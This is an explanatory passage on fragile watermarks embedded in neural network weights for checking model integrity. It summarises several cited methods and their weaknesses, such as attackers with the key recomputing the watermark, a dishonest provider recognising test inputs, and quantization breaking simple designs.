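A fragile watermark is a pattern that the owner puts into a model and that breaks when someone changes the weights. In a simple design, the owner uses a secret key to calculate a check value from the most significant digits of a group of weights, then stores it in their least significant digits. If someone alters the group, the stored value no longer matches the one calculated from the weights.

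Unlike a file hash, a watermark embedded in a model's weights can survive a change of format that leaves the weights unchanged, and it can show where the weights were altered. The watermark in *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) can also restore altered weights. In tests on several networks, it restored them well as long as the attacker had changed less than 20% of them.

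To check this kind of watermark, the verifier needs the weights, which a cloud customer can't see. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2023) instead turns training images into test inputs for which the model gives every answer about the same probability. These inputs detected overall weight changes of about 0.0001. Although it is called watermarking, the method closely resembles sensitive samples. Hoque's filter recognised 99.9% of the images from IBSF, which also looks for inputs with several almost equally likely answers. A dishonest provider could probably recognise Yin's test inputs too.

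An attacker who knows how a watermark in the weights is made and has the key can change the model and then calculate a new watermark, just as an attacker can recalculate a checksum. Quantization also discards the least significant digits, so a legitimate conversion destroys the simple design above. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (2024) cites semi-fragile designs, which are meant to survive mild changes. The owner has to decide which changes count as mild, but a targeted edit can change the weights less than the rounding in a legitimate conversion does.
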